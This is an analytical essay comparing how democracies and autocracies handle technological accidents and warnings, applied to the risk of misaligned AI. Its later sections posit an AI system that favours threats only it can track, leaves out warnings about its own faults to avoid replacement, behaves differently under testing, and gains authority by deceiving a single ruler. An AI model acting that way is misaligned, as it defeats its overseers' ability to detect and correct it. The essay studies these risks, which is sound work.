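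The Banqiao dam in China's Henan province collapsed in August 1975 after a typhoon, along with dozens of smaller dams. Estimates of the deaths range from about 26,000 to over 200,000 when they include the famine and disease that followed. The hydrologist Chen Xing had objected to the region's dam-building and called for more sluice gates, but officials dismissed him as too conservative. The government kept the records secret until 2005.

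Democracies have also prosecuted people for warning about dams. The Italian journalist Tina Merlin was tried for spreading false news after she reported the danger from the Vajont dam. The court acquitted her and her newspaper could print the warning, but the owners still filled the reservoir. In 1963, a landslide into it killed about 2,000 people.

### American failures

Reactors in democracies have had serious accidents too. Bodanski (2004) describes partial melting of the fuel at Lucens in Switzerland in 1969 and a fire that badly damaged the control systems at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975. At the SL-1 reactor in Idaho, a power surge threw the reactor vessel about nine feet upwards, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Core Damage*.

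The closest match to the Ignalina warning came from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a relief valve stuck open in September 1977 and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer, urged the company to send new instructions to other plants. It had not done so by March 1979, when much the same sequence at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted about half the core. The response was very different from the Soviet one. Within seven months of the accident, a presidential commission published an account of the unsent instructions, and the industry founded an institute to share experience between plants. The IAEA's director general wrote that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island, which might have helped at Chernobyl.

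Three months before the Chernobyl explosion, the space shuttle Challenger broke up, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had advised against the launch the night before because the rubber seals stiffened in the cold. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected. As shuttles with damaged seals kept returning safely, NASA and its contractor had come to regard the damage as acceptable, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan later called the "normalization of deviance". RBMK engineers seem to have reasoned similarly about conditions that had not yet arisen.

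By June 1986 a commission had published the engineers' objections to launching Challenger and the fault in the seals. Thiokol demoted Allan McDonald, an engineer who had testified, but members of Congress intervened, and he went on to lead the redesign. A Soviet engineer was unlikely to receive such protection in 1986. Even so, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and investigators found many of the same habits in the agency.

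Boeing's 737 MAX is the case most like AI, because its faulty software overrode the pilots. The software, which Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual, pushed the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. It caused crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix about 15 more might follow over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying. China's regulator grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, two days before the FAA did.

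Democratic governments have done worst where they worked in secret. In *Plutopia* (2013), the historian Kate Brown compares Mayak with Hanford, the American plutonium plant in Washington State. She estimates that each released at least 200 million curies of radioactivity over four decades, several times as much as Chernobyl. In her account, both governments built comfortable towns whose residents accepted secrecy and restrictions in exchange for security and good pay, while less privileged workers did much of the dirtiest work. In 1949 Hanford's managers deliberately released a cloud of radioactive iodine in an experiment, and people living downwind did not learn of it until 1986, a longer delay than at Kyshtym. The experiment became public because local campaigners and journalists pressed for the files and a government department eventually had to release them.

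For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan went through declassified records on American nuclear weapons and found a long series of near-accidents behind an apparently excellent safety record. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing a fence, thinking it was an intruder. His alarm set off the wrong bell at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters were preparing to take off when an officer stopped them. Sagan found that units had reasons to hide such incidents, and that their superiors often treated a narrow escape as proof that the safeguards worked. Military discipline can make a unit reliable, but it also encourages the loyalty and secrecy that hide mistakes from outsiders.

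Scott Sagan could write *The Limits of Safety*, his study of nuclear near-accidents, because the United States declassified the records. Historians have less access to Soviet files and very little to Chinese ones, so a count of known near-accidents would make democracies look more dangerous relative to dictatorships than they are. In the American cases, independent checks often failed to prevent the accident but usually forced an explanation afterwards. Where secrecy kept those checks out, as at Hanford, the United States behaved much like a dictatorship.

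### Comparisons across countries

Statistical studies can include countries that are not well-known examples, but very few compare industrial, nuclear or aviation accidents by type of government. The nearest evidence therefore concerns natural disasters and corruption.

The economist Matthew Kahn studied deaths from natural disasters in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. According to Ahlbom and Povitkina's *Gimme Shelter* (2016), he found significantly higher death tolls in less democratic countries and lower ones in countries with stronger rule of law and less corruption.

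Their own study, later published under the names Persson and Povitkina, covers 125 countries and measures the average number of people affected per natural disaster. It scores democracy and quality of government (low corruption, law and order, and a competent bureaucracy) from 0 to 10. With no other variables included, each extra point of democracy was associated with about 36% fewer people affected, and each extra point of quality with about 40% fewer. (The study reports 56.5% and 67.5%, but those figures come from an error in converting its logarithmic coefficients.) After adjustment for income, population and the number of disasters, the figure for democracy fell to about 13% and the one for quality to almost zero.

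They then let the effect of democracy depend on the quality of government. Their coefficients imply the following:

| Quality of government (0–10) | People affected per disaster, for one more point of democracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 30% more |
| 4 | about 5% more |
| 6 | about 15% fewer |
| 8 | about 31% fewer |
| 10 | about 45% fewer |

Democracy clearly helped only above a quality score of about 6, roughly Poland's level. Below about 3, roughly Bangladesh's level, democracy was associated with more people affected. Some of that association may reflect better counting, since a corrupt democracy with a free press will probably report more victims than a corrupt dictatorship. The study has no democracy scores for Singapore, Qatar, Kuwait or Bahrain, which are some of the best-run authoritarian states. It also finds no effect when it follows the same country over time. Countries that differ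 in democracy also differ in many other ways, and adjusting for income accounts for only some of those differences.

In *Public sector corruption and the probability of technological disasters*, Yamamura (2011) counted industrial, transport and other technological disasters in 98 countries from 1984 to 2008, with 86 or 92 of the countries in each of his main calculations. Before adjustment for wealth or size, less corrupt countries averaged 1.17 disasters a year and more corrupt ones 2.58. When Yamamura adjusted for these and for fixed differences between countries, one point less corruption on a scale of 0 to 6 went with about 9% fewer disasters on one index and 19% fewer on another.

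He also tried to rule out reverse causation by predicting corruption from a country's legal tradition and its share of Catholics. The estimated effect was then between 56% and 92% per point. Those estimates are hard to believe, because legal tradition and religion could affect accidents in many ways other than through corruption. Corruption is also a poor stand-in for dictatorship. India, a democracy, is one of the three countries with by far the most disasters, alongside China and Nigeria, and the sample leaves out Russia and the Soviet Union.

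*The Risk Implications of Globalisation* (Beck 2016) examined 105 major industrial disasters since 1971 and found significantly more deaths per accident in developing countries. It grouped countries by level of development, not by type of government. The most notorious disaster it discusses, the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, happened in democratic India at a plant belonging to an American company. Together, the studies suggest that honest and competent administration makes technology safer, and that democracy has a smaller and less certain effect. They largely do not test how safe technology is under an honest, competent dictatorship.

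### Deaths that officials do not report

The reliability of accident statistics depends on the officials and journalists who collect them. In 2004 China's central government set each province "death ceilings" for several kinds of accident, and exceeding them hurt officials' chances of promotion. Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared reported deaths with the ceilings and found many provinces just under the limit and very few just over it. If a province's ceiling is 100, honest reporting should produce a total of 101 about as often as 99, so the sharp drop suggests that officials were adjusting the numbers. Fisman and Wang also found that reported deaths fell more in provinces that gave city officials their own safety incentives, and some of that improvement may have been real.

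The problem has since become harder to study because, as Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) write in *Dying to Survive*, the government stopped releasing information on industrial accidents from 2018. They instead counted accidents from news reports, which officials cannot revise later, although censors can prevent their publication. To test whether censorship had distorted their results, they repeated the analysis using only accidents with up to three deaths, and again after adding official data, and found similar results.

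Government by targets can also reduce safety when the targets concern something else. A strict environmental law took effect in China in January 2015, and pollution became part of how the state evaluated local officials. One study found that accidents in heavily polluting industries then rose by about 60% relative to cleaner ones. Listed companies in the polluting industries also cut their spending on safety, apparently to pay for compliance. A democracy could make the same mistake, but its unions, courts and newspapers would have more chance of exposing the rise in accidents.

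Underreporting biases international comparisons in favour of autocracies. The disaster database used by Yamamura and by Ahlbom and Povitkina draws on press agencies, UN bodies, insurers and other sources, which probably miss more accidents in countries with a controlled press. The true gap between autocracies and democracies may therefore be larger than the studies show.

### Safer mines and airlines in China

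China's coal mines are the best evidence that an authoritarian government can make a dangerous industry safer. Official figures put coal mining deaths at 6,995 in 2002 and 333 in 2018, while output more than doubled. Even if officials reported every death in 2002, they would have had to hide about 20 out of every 21 in 2018 for the true number not to have fallen, which is implausible. The government closed thousands of small, dangerous mines, often over the objections of local officials who profited from them.

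Chinese airlines had a poor safety record in the early 1990s, but they had no fatal airliner crash between August 2010 and March 2022, when a China Eastern jet crashed. The loss of an airliner is hard to hide, so this record is more trustworthy than the one for mines. China's regulator had worked closely with Boeing and the FAA and had to satisfy international auditors, which gave Chinese aviation some outside checks that Soviet reactors never had. That openness had limits, since two years after the 2022 crash the regulator had published only brief interim statements and had not given a cause.

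Authoritarian governments can therefore achieve very good safety, at least when they make it a priority and can see the results. A ruler who cared about AI safety as much as the Chinese government came to care about mine deaths might do well.

### What carries over to AI

Accidents in these fields are hard to miss once they happen. On 28 April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radioactivity from Chernobyl before the Soviet government had announced the accident. Neighbouring countries would have no comparable physical signal to measure if a misaligned AI system were quietly gaining authority.

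Defects in an AI system may also be harder to detect than defects in a reactor. The engineers at Ignalina found the rod problem by lowering rods and reading their instruments, and the reactor behaved the same way whether or not anyone was measuring. An AI system may behave differently when it recognises a test, so even a careful test might miss a fault like the one at Ignalina. Soviet engineers at least knew about the defects that their superiors ignored, but a deceptive AI system could have defects that no engineer knows about.

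This weakens the analogy with Chinese mines in particular, because Beijing's method depended on counting deaths and punishing officials for high numbers. If a ruler set a ceiling on AI failures, officials would have the same reason to hide them as they had to hide accidents. If an AI system compiled the reports, it might have its own reason to help hide the failures. Concealment would therefore carry over to AI more easily than the safety gains. The dictator's dilemma, in which fear keeps bad news from a ruler, is a separate question.

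Damage in the accidents above was also limited. The Soviet Union lost one reactor and could refit the others, and American investigators could learn from Three Mile Island because the country around it still worked. The main advantage of democracies in this record is that they are better able to find out what went wrong and make the findings public. That helps against a misaligned takeover only if smaller failures come first and people respond to them. The AI incidents of 2026 suggest that some smaller failures do come first. If the first unmistakable failure is the takeover itself, preventing it depends on acting on earlier warnings, and the democratic record on that is only somewhat better, as the Davis-Besse memo and the Challenger engineers' warnings show.

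Autocracies would keep one advantage, because a ruler who accepted proof that a widely used AI system was dangerous could probably withdraw it faster than a democracy could, provided the state could still run without it. China grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did and closed mines that local interests wanted open. But somebody would first have to find the fault and persuade the ruler of it. The accident record therefore supports a higher risk for autocracies at the second step, failing to notice, more strongly than at the first.

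Hanford's record suggests that a democracy could lose much of its safety advantage by developing AI in secret. A classified military AI project would have few outside engineers to criticise it, and journalists might take decades to learn of its failures. Outside checks can improve safety even under an authoritarian government, as they did in Chinese aviation, where airlines had to satisfy foreign manufacturers and auditors. AI has no comparable system of international inspection, so an autocracy that wanted such checks would have to invite them.

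## How warnings about AI failures reach a ruler or fail to

Chernobyl showed that engineers' knowledge of a defect does little good unless someone with the power to act on it does so. In an AI-enabled autocracy, the ruler may be the only person with that power. Noticing a misaligned system in time, the second of the five steps, therefore depends largely on whether a warning from someone close to the system reaches him.

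### One warning on its way up

In the earlier example of the interior ministry, an AI system ranks security threats and has learned to favour those that only it can track. An engineer compares its rankings with police records and finds that no other source confirms a growing share of the top threats. She is about 30% sure that something is badly wrong. If she reports it and is right, her superiors will probably take the credit for finding the fault. But if she is wrong, she will have raised a false alarm about a system that the ruler praised on television, and somebody may question her loyalty.

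Five people, starting with her, decide in turn whether to pass the warning on and how to word it.

| Who has the warning | What this person gains by softening it | What this person passes on |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer | Nobody accuses her of sabotage | "A growing share of top-ranked threats has no outside confirmation" |
| The head of her team | He chose the training data, so a serious fault would be his fault | "Some rankings need further confirmation" |
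| The department director | Her budget grew when the system replaced 400 analysts, and the supplier assures her that it works | "A review of accuracy is under way" |
| The minister | He recommended the system, and the defence minister wants his job | "The system is performing well, with routine adjustments" |
| The ruler's chief of staff | He keeps the ruler's trust by bringing him only what matters | A line in a weekly summary, or nothing |

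The ruler reads nothing that would make him switch the system off, even though nobody in this chain has to lie. The director has in fact ordered a review, and the minister does expect routine adjustments.

Such losses add up quickly. If, hypothetically, each of the five has an 80% chance of forwarding a recognisable version of the warning, it reaches the ruler about 33% of the time (0.8^5). At 90% each, it would arrive 59% of the time, and at 70%, 17%.

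A newspaper, a court hearing the appeal of a wrongly arrested man, and a rival agency whose records contradict the rankings could also alert the ruler to the problem. If each independently has a 30% chance of doing so, all three fail about 34% of the time (0.7^3). The ministry's chain fails 67% of the time, so all four fail together about 23% of the time. The warning then reaches the ruler about 77% of the time, up from 33%, even though no outside channel is reliable and officials in the ministry are no more willing to report problems.

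The calculation holds only if the outside channels are independent, but a ruler who can silence the newspaper can usually instruct the court too. If there is a 50% chance that the government closes all three channels at once, the overall figure falls to about 55%. In a pluralistic society, the warning may not need to reach the country's leader, because a judge who hears the appeal could suspend the system herself.

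### Why praise tells a ruler so little

The economist Ronald Wintrobe begins *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998) with the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities that held musical contests sent him every available prize, and he concluded that the Greeks were the only people who really listened to music. He could learn nothing about his playing from the prizes, since the cities would have sent them however he played.

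Wintrobe's dilemma is that the more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to say anything that might displease him. He therefore knows less about what they think and has more reason to feel insecure.

The economist Timur Kuran calls what the subjects do preference falsification, publicly expressing a view that differs from one's private view because of the likely consequences. It is common. In *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), a survey of Chinese social media users, 90.4% of 523 respondents admitted to at least some self-censorship. Preference falsification also misleads people other than the ruler. If three engineers privately doubt an AI system and each hears the other two praise it, each may decide she is mistaken.

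The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu is a standard example of a ruler whom warnings failed to reach. In December 1989, four days before his execution, he addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled in Bucharest and was visibly shocked when it jeered.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, turned the dilemma into a mathematical model. In it, a popular ruler always sees signs of public support. An unpopular one sees them with probability q, which rises as the regime becomes more repressive. If the ruler initially thinks he is popular with probability p, then after seeing support he should raise that to

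p / (p + (1 − p)q)

With p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, applause raises his confidence from 40% to 87%. With q = 0.8, applause raises it only to 45%, so he learns almost nothing.

The same formula applies to reports about an AI system. Suppose the system has a 10% chance of a serious fault, and officials always describe a sound system as sound. If they also describe a faulty system as sound 10% of the time, a good report lowers the chance of a fault to about 1%. If they do so 80% of the time, a good report lowers it only to about 8%. A ruler who understood this would pay little attention to good reports, but Ceauşescu apparently believed his crowds were sincere.

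Gehlbach and colleagues do not fully accept Wintrobe's conclusion that a more powerful dictator has more to fear. Repression leaves the ruler ignorant, but it also makes mobilising the security forces against a threat that may not exist cheaper. In their model, a very repressive ruler mobilises whenever he is in doubt, so his ignorance costs him money but he stays in power.

This is a good reply to the claim that badly informed dictators are bound to fall, but it helps a ruler much less against misaligned AI. The equivalent precaution would be to switch off a system without proof that anything is wrong. If his police and tax offices depend on that system, he would give up much of his power by doing so. And if the system already runs the security forces, he cannot mobilise them against it.

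### Growth figures and night lights

No study counts the warnings that never reached a dictator, but researchers can compare official figures with data that officials cannot alter. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez 2022) compares official GDP growth with satellite measurements of how bright countries are at night. Places generally get brighter as their economies grow, and governments have little reason or ability to fake the brightness.

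According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, Luis Martínez's "How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?" compares reported economic growth with satellite records of nighttime light in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, using Freedom House's index to measure democracy. The same growth in light went with higher reported economic growth in autocracies than in democracies. The paper's main estimate is that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%, so that true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%.

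The gap between autocracies' reported growth and their light remained after Martinez adjusted for many differences between countries, which makes it less likely that their economies just produce less light per unit of growth, for instance because they consist of different industries. The gap was also larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced weaker constraints. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez said that the excess was concentrated in public investment and government consumption, which no outsider checks. He found no such inflation in trade figures, which other countries can compare with their own. This pattern is hard to explain except by falsification, and it suggests that an outside check can keep even an autocracy from falsifying its figures. Martinez told VOA (2022) that journalists, opposition legislators and freedom of information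 requests provide such checks in democracies.

These figures are what autocracies report publicly, and their rulers may have better information. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then a provincial party secretary and later China's prime minister, reportedly told American diplomats that growth figures were "for reference only" and that he looked at electricity use and similar measures instead (press article reposted by Volewica, 2023). So at least some senior officials allow for falsification by their subordinates. Li could use electricity as a check because the officials who compiled the growth figures did not control the meters. A ruler checking on an AI system would likewise need a measure that the system could not influence, which becomes harder to find as the system takes over more of the administration.

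### Grain in 1959

Poor information at the centre probably did enormous harm in the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, put rural deaths at between 16.5 and 45 million. In an earlier draft, Meng and colleagues estimated that food production fell 13% in 1959 but was still almost three times what was needed to prevent famine deaths. They also found that rural death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person, the reverse of the usual pattern.

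Their explanation is the way the state collected grain. It set quotas in advance, based on expected harvests, and took a larger share from more productive regions. Suppose people need 100 units of grain each. One region expects to harvest 200 units per person and has a quota of 90, while another expects 120 and has a quota of 10. Both would have 110 left. If both harvests fall by 20% and the quotas stay the same, the more productive region is left with 70 and the less productive one with 86, so hunger is worse in the region that grew more food.

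Meng and colleagues argue that the central government could not gather and act on new information quickly enough to adjust grain quotas to the actual harvest. Their account does not depend on officials lying, so the famine is better evidence that a centralised state can be slow to correct itself than that fear silenced particular officials. The government did overstate grain production during the Great Leap Forward, the industrialisation campaign of those years, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that false records of production and deaths could bias their estimates.

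### Covid-19 deaths

Studies of the pandemic give a more mixed picture. A year into the pandemic, democracies had reported an average of 3.7 times as many Covid-19 deaths per person as autocracies. *Political regime and COVID 19 death rate* (Cassan and Van Steenvoort, 2021) compared three explanations for the gap: autocracies controlled the disease better, they hid deaths, or they differed in other ways, such as having younger populations and less capacity to test.

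Cassan and Van Steenvoort compared regimes using daily figures from 137 countries. They adjusted first for fixed characteristics such as age, income, hospital beds and air pollution, and then for the strictness of each government's measures. These adjustments removed almost all of the gap between regimes in the first months of the pandemic, but not a second gap that opened after about eight months. They attribute the second gap to manipulation, which they estimate hid about 400,000 deaths, or 13% of the total. They found little support for the idea that autocracies controlled the disease better, although other researchers they cite had argued for it.

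The early result suggests that a suspiciously good figure from an autocracy isn't necessarily false. The later result is weaker than it looks, because its method counts any difference that the adjustments failed to capture as manipulation. Like the growth figures, it also concerns published data, and a health minister could have privately kept an accurate count.

### AI trained on censored text

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that a ruler who hopes AI will find the truth in spite of his officials can still be misled by them. It disputes Harari's earlier argument that AI could turn the concentration of information, a weakness of twentieth-century dictatorships, into a strength. Machine learning finds patterns in the data it receives. If frightened citizens and ambitious officials supply distorted data, the system reproduces the distortions and presents them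 to the ruler as objective findings. He acts on them, people adjust their behaviour in response, and that behaviour becomes the next round of data. Democracies have feedback loops too, but open criticism gives them more chances to break out.

An AI administration could miss its own faults. Suppose a ministry trains a system on past failure reports to predict which departments' AI tools need inspection. Departments that hide failures look safe, so inspectors skip them and the failures stay unreported. The next version of the system is then even more confident that these departments are safe.

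In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), Farrell described the 2022 essay's arguments as "plausibility claims" and pointed to better evidence from Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student. Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, with a model that a Chinese company used to detect politically sensitive content. The more censorship and repression there had already been, the less accurate the model was. According to Yang's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), accuracy fell further in crises, when people say what they really think. More data of the same kind barely improved accuracy, but adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter helped.

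Yang's experiment measured how well a model finds dissent, not how well it advises a ruler. It does show that censorship damages the data in a way that more data does not repair, and it suggests that a dictator's AI depends partly on free speech in other countries.

Newer studies look at large language models. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched a large open collection of Chinese-language web text for passages that closely matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. About 1.64% of all documents matched, and the share ranged from about 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss the rest.

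Waight and colleagues then trained Llama 2, an open model, further on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Human judges who compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in two languages found the Chinese version more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose each version about equally often. Across 37 countries, in those where the press was less free, models were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English.

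Only the first of these results shows a cause directly, and nobody outside the companies knows how closely the experiment resembles the way they train their models. The problem does not seem to be fading, though. Solomon Messing, one of the paper's authors, reran the audits on newer models and reported on his website, solomonmg, that the pattern held, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers.

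Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* that state media supplied only 0.19% of the pages in a large English web collection in 2025. The share of state media pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, and the last sharp rise came mostly from independent outlets blocking the programs that collect web text. State media supply a larger share of the pages in languages with little text online. They supplied 17.8% of all the Uyghur pages, and governments controlled the outlets behind more than half of those.

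*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) measured a related effect in the sources AI systems cite. When people asked about a country in its own language, 16.7% of citations to that country's outlets were to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English.

These studies measure praise for governments. None tested whether a model trained on state text also plays down technical failures in the government's own systems. It probably would, at least for failures that have become politically embarrassing, because the text would contain few frank accounts of them. The engineers' internal records might still be accurate, and a ruler who trained models on those records would avoid part of the problem.

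### Other ways for a ruler to find out

Dictators know about the dilemma and have found ways to ease it. Farrell mentions petition systems and opinion polls that only officials can see. Gehlbach and colleagues show that partly competitive elections can reveal some discontent in a way the ruler controls. China's central government monitors what people write online while preventing them from using the internet to organise, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021).

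In *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009), Egorov, Guriev and Sonin argue that a free press helps a dictator see which officials are failing, and that he values this more when his income depends on competent administration. A ruler with plenty of oil can tolerate bad officials, so he censors more. A ruler whose AI systems produce most of the country's wealth might likewise stop caring whether newspapers expose incompetent officials. But he would still need those systems to work, so he might tolerate technical criticism while banning political criticism.

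These channels clearly work to some extent. A commenter on Farrell's post pointed out that the Chinese regime has lasted since 1949 by relying on local officials and informants, without especially good data about public opinion. But Egorov and Sonin (2024) observe that dictators almost as a rule end up in an "informational vacuum", surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates.

These channels also convey some kinds of bad news better than others. China relaxed its strict Covid-19 controls in December 2022, weeks after protests in several cities. Millions of people had experienced the lockdowns and knew what to complain about. Petitioners might report that an AI system had wrongly arrested their relatives, but they could not tell whether the cause was a careless official, a software error or a goal that nobody intended the system to have.

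A rival agency with its own engineers is a more useful source of warnings, because it could examine the system and would want to embarrass the ministry that bought it. But that motive also gives the ruler reason not to simply believe the agency. If nine of the defence ministry's ten previous alarms about the interior ministry's systems were false, he may reasonably ignore the eleventh.

Local officials can also distort any automated channel. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes a 2022 banking scandal in Henan province, where officials reportedly turned depositors' Covid-19 health codes red to stop them travelling to protest. It adds that officials suppress alerts when the leadership wants stability and inflate them when it wants vigilance. Too many false alerts could cause a ruler to miss the engineer's warning, just as suppressing it would.

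### Companies hide bad news too

People in democracies also fear their superiors, and companies there also withhold bad news, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. Engineers at an AI company may own shares that would lose value if they spoke up. Martinez's estimate that autocracies exaggerate GDP growth by 35% is relative to democracies, so it leaves out any exaggeration common to both.

Suppose, in the invented example, that people inside a company are more timid than those in the ministry, and each forwards a warning only 70% of the time. The internal chain then delivers the warning 17% of the time, half as often as the ministry's. With the three outside channels, the warning still arrives about 71% of the time. Pluralistic societies therefore do not need braver employees to be better at noticing AI failures, as long as outsiders can find out what is going on.

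Journalists and courts have difficulty providing outside channels for warnings about AI because they cannot inspect a model inside a company's data centre, and much of the relevant knowledge is a trade secret. If each outside channel has only a 10% chance of success, then even with the original 80% inside the company, the warning arrives about half the time. That is still better than 33%, but the advantage is much smaller.

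### AI that reports directly to the ruler

AI could also let a ruler bypass frightened officials. A ruler could give one system access to every ministry's raw records and ask it what was going wrong. The system would have no career to protect and no rival in the defence ministry, and it could read the engineer's comparison with the police records within minutes of her saving the file. If it passed on 95% of real problems, it would do better than the five officials (33%) and better than the officials, press, courts and rival agency combined (77%).

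This reply is persuasive for ordinary bad news. A system that compared satellite images of the fields with the grain quotas might have helped in 1959. But it would still depend on people for much of its data, and Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that automation makes bad data look authoritative. It might also learn to flatter the ruler as a courtier does, though not out of fear. If he rewards reports that please him, training will favour those reports.

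The reply fails when the system reporting to the ruler is itself at fault. The threat-ranking system in the example has the goal of keeping its reports in use, and a warning that it was malfunctioning might lead the ministry to replace it, so it has a reason to leave that warning out. If it passed on 95% of other problems but only 5% of warnings about itself, the ruler would hear about the fault 5% of the time, compared with 33% when he relied on the timid officials he had dismissed. If the press, courts and rival agencies could also reveal the fault, he would still hear about it roughly two-thirds of the time.

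A ruler would have good reason to trust the AI system. He could check a thousand of its reports on harvests and corrupt governors and find nearly all of them accurate. Each successful check would make him less inclined to keep paying for other sources, although none would test whether the system reported honestly on itself.

A second AI system could monitor the first. Ideally it would come from a different developer, so that the two were less likely to share a fault. When their outputs conflicted, the ruler would need someone who understood both systems well enough to judge between them. His best option would probably be to appoint a few engineers with direct access to him and promise never to fire them for raising a false alarm. But they would have to rely on his word, because no court could enforce the promise.

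## Gaining authority by persuading or deceiving one ruler

Even if no warning stops the threat-ranking system in the interior ministry, it only writes reports. To endanger the state, it has to gain authority, which is the third of the five steps. It could do this by getting permission to assign officers and approve arrests. In an AI-enabled autocracy, the ruler can grant that permission by himself, so the system's chances depend on whether it can persuade or deceive him.

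### Harari's argument

Harari makes the best-known case that one ruler is an easier target than a democracy, in his book *Nexus* (2024) and in an essay for Wired, *Dictatorships Will Be Vulnerable to Algorithms*. He also gave the argument in an interview, SpotMedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*. It has four premises:

1. Autocrats have had most to fear from their own subordinates, who overthrew them or turned them into puppets.
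2. An AI system that advises a ruler and acts on his behalf is a subordinate, and it may become more powerful than he is.
3. In a highly centralised state, an AI system needs to manipulate only one person, the ruler, to control everything else.
4. In a decentralised state such as the United States, an AI system that manipulated the president could still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and campaign groups.

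The argument for calling AI a subordinate, and not just a tool, is that it can act in ways nobody chose. Martin (2026) explains in *AI futures*, a review of *Nexus*, that Harari regards the printing press and radio as passive tools, whereas AI does not always do what its makers ask. Another review, Barcelona City Council's *Nexus*, describes Harari's view of democracy as a network in which the branches of government, the press and universities keep one another in check.

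Four years earlier, Harari had described one way this could happen in a conversation with Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, which Barmé (2020) published in *Viral Alarm*. He imagined the Chinese Communist Party letting an algorithm choose its local officials. The algorithm learns from data on all the party's members, and soon nobody understands why it promotes one person over another, but the leaders trust it. By the time they realize they have lost control, it is too late, because the algorithm has appointed everyone below them. Stalin took over the Soviet Communist Party in a similar way. As general secretary from 1922, he controlled appointments, and within a few years the officials who owed him their jobs could outvote his rivals.

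In the 2020 version, the algorithm had to convince "a handful of people", but in the later interview it had to manipulate only one person. The difference matters because few dictators today rule entirely alone.

### Tiberius and Sejanus

Harari illustrates the danger with the Roman emperor Tiberius. Sejanus, who commanded the emperor's bodyguard, the Praetorian Guard, encouraged Tiberius to leave Rome, and the emperor eventually settled on Capri. Sejanus then controlled most of the information that reached Tiberius. In Harari's account, power lies where the channels of information meet, so Sejanus became the real ruler and Tiberius his puppet. An AI system that read every report before the ruler did would be in Sejanus's position.

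The Roman historian Tacitus, writing in the early second century, supports much of this. He wrote that Sejanus wanted Tiberius out of the city so that he could decide who saw the emperor and monitor most of his letters, which soldiers carried. Sejanus also fed the emperor's suspicions of Agrippina, the widow of his adopted son, until Tiberius banished her. But Tacitus doubted that Sejanus was the real reason for the move to Capri, because Tiberius stayed away from Rome for six years after Sejanus died.

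The end of the story fits Harari's argument less well, because Tiberius, the supposed puppet, brought Sejanus down. According to the historian Josephus, the emperor's sister-in-law Antonia warned him of a plot in a letter that a trusted slave carried to Capri. In AD 31 Tiberius sent the Senate a letter denouncing Sejanus, who was executed the same day. The historian Cassius Dio writes that Tiberius had secretly given command of the guard to another officer, Macro, who sent the guardsmen back to their camp while Rome's night watch surrounded the building where the Senate was meeting.

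Modern historians disagree about whether Sejanus was plotting against Tiberius. If the ancient accounts are right, Tiberius survived because one letter bypassed Sejanus, and because Rome had a second officer, Macro, and a second armed force that Sejanus did not command. But Tacitus writes that Macro himself had Tiberius smothered in AD 37, although ancient accounts of the death differ.

### How dictators lose power

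The political scientist Milan Svolik tested the claim about subordinates in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). He counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008:

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by people inside the regime | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
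| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Harari is therefore right about where the danger to dictators came from, at least for that period. The count leaves out leaders who died in office or left according to the rules, and coups have become rarer since the Cold War.

Svolik's figures are weaker evidence about AI than they seem. Most of these coups were carried out by people who already commanded soldiers, whereas an AI adviser commands none until someone gives it some. The figures also exclude cases where a subordinate secretly ruled through a dictator who kept his title. Harari thinks this is the most likely outcome with AI, and the evidence for it consists of individual cases like that of Sejanus.

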